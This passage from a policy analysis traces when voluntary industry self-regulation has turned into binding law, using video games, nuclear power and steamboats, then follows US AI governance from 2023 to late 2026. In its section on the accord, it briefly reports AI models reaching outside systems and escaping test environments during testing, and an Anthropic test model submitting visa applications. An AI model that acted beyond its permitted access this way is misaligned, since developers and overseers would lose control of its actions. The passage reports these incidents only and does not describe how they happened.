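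At first, the ratings did little to keep children from buying games meant for older players. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to buy games rated M, for players 17 and over. In 2000, six years after the industry created the board, 85 percent of them succeeded. That figure fell to 20 percent by 2009 and 13 percent by 2011, when it was 38 percent for R-rated films on DVD. The commission told Congress in 2009 that the games industry had the strongest self-regulatory code of the three entertainment industries it studied. But most of the improvement came while the commission was publishing these results and several states were trying to ban such sales, so the rating system was only partly responsible.

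California's 2005 law set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting certain violent games to anyone under 18. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two. The majority held that the Constitution protects video games as speech and that California had not shown that they harmed children. It also cited the industry's voluntary ratings and the commission's findings, reasoning that the remaining gap in enforcement was too small to justify the law.

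Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that one in five teenagers could still buy the games and predicted that the ruling would reduce the industry's incentive to police itself. In the commission's next test, published in 2013, the share of teenagers who could buy them was again 13 percent. This is only one test, but it suggests that shops had other reasons to keep checking ages, including their reputation with parents and their agreements with the industry.

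Cusumano and colleagues note that ratings did little harm to the companies' business. By contrast, tobacco companies, whose sales depended on television advertising, resisted serious limits until regulators were considering a ban. They then offered to withdraw the advertisements in return for protection from antitrust law, but Congress banned the advertisements anyway.

Critics doubt that the games board should depend on the companies it rates for its funding and for the material its raters see. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission found that publishers had marketed 83 of the 118 M-rated games it examined to children under 17. In 2005 players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board's raters had not seen it because they relied on what the publisher submitted. The board changed the rating to adults only, and major shops removed the game.

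Film ratings may show the long-term effect of these incentives, since a rating system can satisfy legislators for decades while its standards shift towards what sells. Cusumano and colleagues cite research finding that the American film industry's board gives violent films with strong teenage appeal milder ratings than government boards abroad do.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry had never before tried to make an industry-wide plan for safety problems in running its plants. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they still fund.

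The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already fine an operator or close its plant, and it added many requirements after the accident. INPO therefore did not replace law or prevent it. Its inspectors looked at things that rules cover poorly, such as whether managers listened to bad news or crews learned from accidents elsewhere. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from the industry's fear that a disaster at one plant would turn the public against all of them. Well-run utilities therefore had a direct interest in how the worst-run ones performed. Utilities also mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

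INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit plants and grade them. At private meetings, INPO showed chief executives how their plants compared, and the industry's insurer used its assessments in setting premiums. Executives who might have fought a government inspector found it harder to dismiss criticism from their peers.

The commission and INPO worked together in the case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. In March 1987 the commission, which could stop the reactor at once, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the people who ran the company that owned the plant by telling its board that management was at fault, and the two top executives left soon afterwards.

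Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Stricter rules and better equipment contributed too, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from INPO.

In 1982 Congress told the commission to set standards for training plant workers. Instead of a binding rule, the commission issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that the standards had to be mandatory. The commission issued a rule in 1993, and utilities could still use INPO's programme to meet it.

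Critics object most to the secrecy, but INPO argues that plant staff speak more frankly when its reports stay private. In 1992 an appeals court let the commission withhold INPO reports that it had received voluntarily, so residents near a plant could not read them. Confidential peer review also failed to catch some serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the commission were inspecting the plant.

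## Under what conditions does law follow informal influence?

Binding rules followed informal oversight of British banks, American prices, American pipelines and European platforms. In the United States, no lasting rule followed for genetic engineering or video games, and the government eventually loosened its existing rules on cryptography. Nuclear power had a statutory regulator throughout. The table compares these cases on seven conditions that might explain the different outcomes.

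A visible failure is one that the voluntary scheme existed to prevent and that outsiders could see. A veto point is a stage of law-making where one actor can stop a bill, as when a committee chairman never schedules a vote. A case counts as having few veto points if an official could issue the rule alone. "Disputed" means the evidence points both ways.

| Case | Visible failure | Companies outside the scheme | Legal power or draft ready | Companies want a common rule | Public attention | Few veto points | Supervisor with staff and knowledge | Binding rule? |
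|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, 1979 |
| US prices and wages | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 1971 |
| US pipelines | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2021 |
| EU platforms | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes, 2022 |
| Genetic engineering | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
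| Cryptography | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No, controls loosened |
| Video games | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disputed | No lasting one |
| Nuclear power | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already in force |

Some of the disputed cells depend on the timing of events. The British public saw the banking crisis in 1973, but Parliament didn't legislate until 1979. The European Commission had already promised a law when it expressed disappointment with its disinformation code. The accident at Three Mile Island came before the nuclear industry had its own inspectors. Other cells depend on whether the wage guideposts count as a scheme, since nobody ever signed up to them.

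### Which conditions separate the cases

Only one condition was clearly present in all four cases where law followed: somebody already had a legal power or a draft law. It was also present in the other four cases, so it can't predict where law will follow. Public attention was nearly as common and doesn't help predict this either.

A visible failure is a better predictor of whether law will follow. Before the rules came, British depositors had rushed to withdraw their money, American prices had kept rising and drivers had queued for petrol. Genetic engineering never had a comparable failure. Video games are the exception, since shops kept selling adult games to teenagers for years. But California could not show that these sales harmed children, and a failure without obvious victims is weaker grounds for a law.

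Veto points matter for a similar reason, since they make a law politically harder to pass, while a failure increases what the law would add. The banking, price and pipeline cases each had a visible failure and few veto points, and no case that ended without a law clearly had both. The European platform law is an exception. It needed the support of the Commission, the European Parliament and a majority of national governments, and no single disaster prompted it. Its sponsors had a wider plan to replace differing national rules, and that seems to have been enough.

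Congress did not write the binding rule itself in any of the six American cases. President Nixon, the pipeline security agency and the nuclear commission all used powers that Congress had already granted. An agency's unused power therefore looks like a much stronger predictor of binding rules than a bill in committee.

The presence of companies outside a voluntary scheme doesn't predict a law as expected. Genetic engineering and cryptography had many such companies, and no law followed. But video games and nuclear power, the two cases that clearly had none, have the longest-lasting industry schemes of the eight. Full coverage may help a voluntary scheme survive, even if gaps in coverage don't by themselves lead to a law.

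Two of the four cases where law followed lacked a supervisor with staff and knowledge, while most of the other cases had one. Perhaps a competent supervisor makes a law seem less urgent.

The table has no clear example of companies wanting a common rule, so it can't test that condition, but older cases can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which began federal aviation certification, because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without it. Big American meatpackers were more reluctant. According to Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), they opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* destroyed public trust in their products, and then supported it provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. In both cases customers' distrust was costing the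 companies sales, and government approval was a way to win customers back.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why laws pass when they do, in a 1984 book based on American health and transport policy. Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that he adapted a theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decisions develop largely independently of one another.

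Kingdon described three "streams". In the problem stream, an issue jumps to the top of the political agenda, often because of a focusing event (a sudden, visible failure). In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop proposals and make them acceptable to each other. In the politics stream, the people in power have a motive and an opportunity to act. Major change happens when the three streams come together during a brief "window of opportunity".

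Attention shifts much faster than proposals develop, so a solution usually has to exist before the crisis. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who prepare a solution and wait for a suitable problem. He compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, since they can use a window of opportunity but can't create one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

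The pipeline case fits this account closely. The Colonial shutdown drew wide attention to the problem. The agency already had voluntary guidelines and an unused power to make rules, so a solution was ready. Petrol queues gave the government a motive to act, and the first directive drew on those guidelines.

British banking fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows badly. Attention peaked in the winter of 1973–74, when no bill was ready, and by the time Parliament acted, the Bank of England thought its improved voluntary system was working. The European directive gave ministers a motive to legislate and then a deadline, which could fairly be called a second window. But the theory explains little if a window can be found for any law afterwards.

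Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that used Kingdon's framework, most of them from a list compiled by a leading proponent. They found that few engaged seriously with wider policy theory and that some had not mastered Kingdon's concepts. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who support the framework, accept in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that researchers have often defined and measured its concepts inconsistently. They also point out that Kingdon designed it to explain how an issue reaches the agenda, and that others later extended it to decisions. This matters because an issue can reach the agenda without leading to a law. Genetic engineering was high on the agenda in 1977, but Congress passed no law on it.

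### Rules written in weeks and rules written over decades

Codification turns an existing practice into a legal duty over years. Emergency rules can take effect within days or weeks of a failure but tend to get the details wrong. The pipeline agency had to rewrite its second directive within about a year, and Nixon's controls lasted less than three years.

Lindsey's history of American steamboats covers a series of such laws over a longer period. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed a safety law that July. The law had district judges appoint inspectors, but it didn't define a safe boiler and required only "suitable" lifeboats. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson during a race with a rival boat, and at least seventy people died. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and Lindsey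 infers that an inspector had approved this.

Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It required pressure tests for boilers, licences for pilots and engineers, and a set number of lifeboats. A text that specific probably drew on earlier drafting. Local officials still enforced it, however. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded with more than 2,400 people and running on a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 or more. The 1871 law that followed kept much of the earlier approach, updated the technical standards and created a national inspection service, whose duties the Coast Guard now carries out.

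The 1852 steamboat law had good rules but a poor inspectorate, which suggests that the lack of competent enforcement did more damage than haste.

The American securities industry has the longest record of slow codification. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes how a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". As gaps appeared, Congress gave the SEC more control, most significantly in 1975, when it made more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. Private regulation continues under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a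 fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

This arrangement has lasted about ninety years, but moving slowly doesn't guarantee a good law. Britain's 1979 Banking Act took years to produce and still had to be replaced in 1987. Europe's disinformation code was converted so slowly that companies could drop promises before it gained legal weight.

Bad rules can also last. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the Act for steam engines of up to fourteen tons, but the same rules later applied to one-ton motor cars. It didn't remove the flag requirement until 1896. Critics have blamed the law for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars, though Lindsey doesn't try to prove this.

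### How far eight cases can be trusted

The eight cases are a hand-picked set of well-documented episodes from different countries and decades. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations, of which eight cases can cover at most eight. In a sample this small, some pair of conditions will often separate the cases that led to law from those that didn't just by chance. The finding about visible failures and few veto points is therefore a hypothesis that other cases could easily overturn.

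The three cases without a lasting law are all American, and two of the four with one are European. The apparent effect of veto points may therefore come from another difference between the political systems, such as stronger courts or better-organised industries. Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements has a similar problem, because the quality of an institution's design varied with the size of the capability gap it had to manage. He also warns that another analyst might rate the same cases differently.

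Hindsight affects the ratings too. Knowing that the Colonial shutdown led to binding rules makes it easy to call it a visible failure. If the agency had done nothing, historians might remember the shutdown only as a week of disruption for drivers. Secrecy hid some of the Bank of England's successes and probably hid others elsewhere, so the table may exaggerate how often informal influence breaks down.

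AI may also differ from all eight technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists differences such as AI's basis in software, its unusually fast progress and the dominance of private companies. It also repeats earlier scholars' warning that a single historical precedent is a sample of one.

### What scholars take from this history

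Writers on AI regulation tend to agree that lawmakers need technical expertise and that rules should be easy to update. They disagree about when to act, sometimes citing the same example. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) credits the early internet's success to industry self-regulation and light rules, and concludes that hasty intervention can do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the same history to conclude that early choices about design and governance are hard to reverse, so policymakers should assess risks from the start. Both readings are consistent with what happened, and one history can't settle whether light rules or locked-in mistakes mattered more. The California report recommends public disclosure and independent checks on companies' safety claims, but doesn't endorse any particular bill.

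Lindsey thinks the Red Flag Act shows the harm of regulating too strictly and too early, and the steamboat laws show the harm of vague rules with weak enforcement.

Sources also disagree about whether a disaster has to come before formal regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives examples where one did. The United States began requiring approval before medicines could be sold only after a poisonous sulfanilamide product killed over 100 people in 1937, and aviation standards rose sharply after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The paper argues that AI auditing should make progress without waiting for a catastrophe, and its best evidence that an industry can do this is the 1926 aviation law. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* is more pessimistic about the recent attempt to legislate without a disaster, judging that the window was "too small for the ambitions thrown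 at it".

Scholars also disagree about whether supervised self-regulation can last as a middle way. Gavoor (*Governing AI Without Agencies*, 2026) expects it to be a main form of American AI governance in the near term, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies. Codification could come later, partly to override conflicting state laws. A Lawfare proposal would give an industry body legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. It suggests the Frontier Model Forum already provides part of this structure.

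Frazier objects that such a body would not stay private for long. If it could keep a model off the market, the Constitution would require close federal supervision, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He prefers several specialised testing bodies, each under an existing agency, with penalties left to the government. The securities record supports him. The nuclear industry's record gives Gavoor some support, since its inspectors have stayed private for more than four decades, though a court forced the commission to make training standards binding.

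CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* warns against judging voluntary schemes by their membership. Many companies joined a US government programme for sharing information on hacking threats, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful.

### Signs that a voluntary arrangement is about to be replaced

These signs come from the same cases, so they share the limits described above. They run roughly from strongest to weakest.

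- **A failure hurts ordinary people, and an agency already has the power to respond.** American pipeline operators had 20 days between the two.
- **Someone outside the arrangement sets a deadline.** For British banks it was a European directive, and for nuclear training standards it was a court ruling.
- **Companies stop opposing a law and start bargaining over its terms.** The meatpackers argued about who would pay for inspection.
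- **Signatories leave or narrow their promises.** Twitter and Google did this before the European code gained legal weight. The same behaviour can also mean that companies no longer expect a law, so it counts only if a bill or rule is already on its way.
- **The government publishes evidence that the scheme is failing.** This is weak alone, because auditors criticised the pipeline programme in 2018 and 2019 and nothing happened until the attack.
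- **The supervisor hires more staff.** The Bank of England's team grew several times over before the 1979 Act, but a growing team may also mean that the voluntary system is working.

Law appears less likely to follow informal influence when a bill's sponsor offers to drop it in return for industry action, as Senator Lieberman did over video games. It also appears less likely when the experts who first raised the alarm change their minds, which helped end the push for a law on genetic engineering.

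## How has Washington's voluntary arrangement with AI developers changed since 2023?

The arrangement between the White House and the AI developers began in July 2023 as a set of public promises. Part of it was binding from October 2023 to January 2025. Since then, the two sides have added testing agreements, an executive order, an unpublished framework and a second set of promises. Congress has not passed a statute on AI models to support any of this.

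### From pledge to order and back

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists them. Some were specific, such as having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses, or publishing what a model can and cannot do. Others hardly restricted anyone, such as the promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

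Judged by the four questions in the opening section, this was a plain voluntary commitment, meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. Morrison Foerster thought the promises might guide a future law, or delay or prevent one, since Congress would be less inclined to rush if companies were already behaving responsibly. Legislators were still gathering information, so the companies had little to fear from Congress in the short run.

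Without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and its safety test results. Those results included whether users could trick the model into bypassing its guardrails, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

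This order meets the definition of formal regulation, although no legislature had voted on it. The duty was public and applied to a class of companies defined by a numerical threshold. The act provides fines and prison terms for wilful refusal, and a company could have challenged the demand in court. Republicans and much of the industry considered the order an overreach.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports the previous September but had not adopted it. Repealing a finished rule would have taken longer, because an agency usually has to go through public comment again, and repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. In the older cases, binding rules came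 more easily where one official could issue them alone. Biden could issue his order that way, but his successor could also cancel it alone.

Some people who spoke to Axios in July 2026 thought the repeal of Biden's order had done harm. By then the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards, and one source said a shared scale for rating such flaws might have prevented this. The argument is weaker than it sounds because, although Biden's order made companies report their test results, officials would still have had to decide how serious a flaw must be before the government acts. They might, however, have had 17 more months of data to help them decide.

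### Testing by agreement

The two testing agreements signed in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, remained in effect after the order was repealed because they did not depend on its reporting requirement. CAISI added three more in May 2026, for a total of five, none of them with Meta.

On the four questions, the agreements differ from the 2023 promises mainly in whom they commit. The government has published only announcements of the agreements, whereas it published the full text of the promises in 2023. But each signatory has made a specific arrangement with a specific office that has staff to carry it out.

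That staff may be too small for the work. Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million the Associated Press reported in November. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI plan. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If CAISI can't test models as fast as companies finish them, either the companies wait or some models are released after limited testing, and a voluntary agreement doesn't settle which.

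### An order that took two attempts

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Until then the Trump administration had mostly described its AI policy as removing restrictions. After the announcement some officials, reportedly led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted a formal process for examining such models before release.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks purportedly relayed an industry fear that a voluntary review would become de facto licensing, slow American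 developers and let China take the lead. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

The draft order was mild. Most of it directed federal agencies to improve the security of their own computers, and the pre-release review was optional. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary cooperation had become the upper limit of federal policy on advanced AI instead of the minimum. They also argued that abandoning the order would not keep the government out of release decisions, because officials would still ask for access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

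Trump signed the order on June 2, without a public ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) identifies two notable differences. The maximum period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted. So the phone calls did change the order in the companies' favor.

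The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in several steps:

- Agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
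- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with any other trusted partner.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting hospitals, banks, utilities and other essential services before the public gets the model.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The clause applies only to that section, and a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal authority untouched. Many readers nevertheless took section 3(c) as a promise that the government would not control releases. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models under a different law. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article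 from a think tank close to the Democrats, calls this a stark contradiction of section 3(c). It probably wasn't one legally, but that would have been little comfort to a developer that had relied on the clause.

The 30-day limit also covers only the government's head start over the other trusted partners. The order does not limit how long a model may then stay with those partners before the public can use it.

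Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Trump's order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press. The order differs from Biden's more than Warner's remark suggests. Biden's order required companies to give the government reports about their models, while Trump's invites them to hand over the models themselves, with no penalty for declining. Officials would learn far more from the models than from reports. Trump's order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

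### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework with the developers. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

This makes the framework hard to place on the scale of force. The answer to the first question is that there is no published rule, but an outsider can only guess at the answers to the others. The order that produced the framework makes participation voluntary, but the public can't check whether the terms include a consequence for leaving early or a way to dispute the finding that a model is covered.

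The government has good reason to keep the framework's hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to score well or badly on them. But it could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company objects without revealing the tests. The pipeline security agency replaced its secret directive with a public one after operators complained for a year, but those operators were legally bound and had strong reason to complain. AI developers have less reason to complain publicly about a framework that may delay their next product.

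### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The first four had also signed the July 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not this time, even though Microsoft had joined the testing agreements in May.

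The Accord followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. They should also stop the model from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
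2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The 2023 commitments mostly listed things for companies to do, while the Accord mostly sets out who checks. This answers one complaint about the earlier promises, that nobody could verify them, but only inside the company, because the text sends the auditors' reports to the board committee and doesn't mention giving them to the public or the government. The design resembles the way a public company checks its accounts, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but in accounting the outside auditor's opinion is public and a false one is punishable by law. The Accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing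 method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's.

The accord also has no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of voluntary commitments, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump expected the companies to police each other, because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". Competitors may watch each other closely, but they can't see inside a rival's training run any better than an outsider can.

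The Accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and committed themselves whether or not that happens, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord treats regulation as only a possibility, whereas the 2023 commitments were meant to fill the time until regulation arrived. On the day of its release, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. If companies volunteer commitments to forestall regulation, they should offer less when the federal threat is weaker, but they offered somewhat more than in 2023, at least on paper. The run of incidents and the growing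 number of state laws are more likely reasons for this than fear of this White House.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which carries antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Companies have a much stronger defense against such a suit if they are following a safety standard set by statute than if they agreed on the standard among themselves. This gives the signatories a reason to want codification beyond any concern about free-riders.

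### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His first public remarks were about staying ahead of China. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

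The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: hacking and critical infrastructure, biology, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

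In the same week, the Force's leaders took a sharper tone with developers than that of the agenda, telling them that late notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. Twenty-one months after Trump cancelled a duty to report test results, his task force was asking the same companies to report incidents, with no legal duty to do so.

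The weight of a warning that something "will not be tolerated" depends on what the speaker can do about it. The Force has no announced power to fine anybody, but some of its members run agencies with enforcement powers. Ferguson's commission could in principle bring a deception case against a signatory that broke the Accord. It is unclear whether he would, given the president's view that the companies should police themselves.

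The Force met the six signatories on December 3 and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have held a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance.

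These dates make it easier to tell when a company has missed a commitment than it was with undated promises, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors would check, and the board committees may be reviewing compliance with standards only days old. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on an American one, adds that the two sides had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, so a company could meet every deadline with a narrow set of controls. The agreement is also still a "nonbinding accord", a phrase quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

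### Where each arrangement falls on the scale

| Arrangement | Published rule? | Whom it binds | What follows a refusal | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 2023 | A published promise | Nobody in law | Embarrassment | None on the promise |
| Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Developers above a computing threshold | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Yes |
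| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Announcements only | At most the five signatories | Lost goodwill and test results | Unlikely |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Yes, but with a classified threshold | Federal agencies | Nothing stated | None that a developer could start under the order |
| Framework, August 2026 | No | Unknown, officially nobody | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Accord and deadlines, September to December 2026 | A published promise with dates | Nobody in law | Embarrassment, perhaps a deception case | None on the promise |

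Only Biden's order counts as formal regulation. Everything since January 2025 has been informal influence. Judged by legal form alone, the arrangement is weaker at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2023.

The arrangement probably has a stronger effect on companies now than it did in 2023. A developer that ignored the White House then had to worry about a law that Congress was nowhere near passing. In 2026 it has to worry that the Commerce Department will send it an export order within days, which the executive branch can do without a vote in Congress.

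### Cooperation or licensing?

People who know this history disagree sharply about it. In July, after negotiations with the government, OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6, which it had first launched to a limited group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC it had been "a very productive process" and that the two sides would improve on it next time. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step. The favorable view has some merit. The government got early access to models that worried it within weeks, where a statute might have taken years, and it shortened the review period when companies objected.

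Developers' praise is weak evidence, however, because the executives giving it need the same officials' goodwill for their next release. They would probably say much the same whichever description is accurate.

The Center for American Progress argues that the president now decides, without authority from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime and that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the power has no public criteria and no appeal. In its hypothetical examples of abuse, an administration could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a favoured rival's went ahead, and nobody outside would know. It proposes replacing the arrangement with a statutory power to restrict a model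 temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

Sacks's camp used the same phrase, de facto licensing, to argue against the May order, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the government should have no settled role at all. Frazier and Rozenshtein have the stronger argument. Cancelling the ceremony didn't stop officials from shaping releases in June. The strongest intervention, the export order, relied on an existing law that officials could have used with or without a voluntary framework.

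Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on what would happen to a developer that released a covered model without asking. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well in the summer of 2026, since both got a nod from the government before wide release, as Axios put it, and no statute required either to wait. But two companies in one summer, one of them under an export order, don't establish a general practice, and because the framework is unpublished, it is hard to tell whether other developers face the same wait.

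The description doesn't fit the Accord at all, because nobody in government approves a company's internal controls, auditor or training runs. So officials have gained considerable control over when a model reaches the public but very little over how a company behaves before that. Yet the incidents that prompted the Accord happened during testing, when models got out of the environments meant to contain them. A review before release comes too late to prevent that kind of failure, and the only federal arrangement that addresses it directly relies on companies to police themselves.

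## What happens when an AI developer refuses a government request?

Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in February 2026. In June, according to the government, it refused to fix or withdraw a new model. Both times, officials responded with a penalty aimed only at Anthropic. Between the two refusals, Anthropic accepted a White House objection to wider access to Mythos, its model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Two weeks after the second refusal, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

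### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody at the department had treated these limits as a security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

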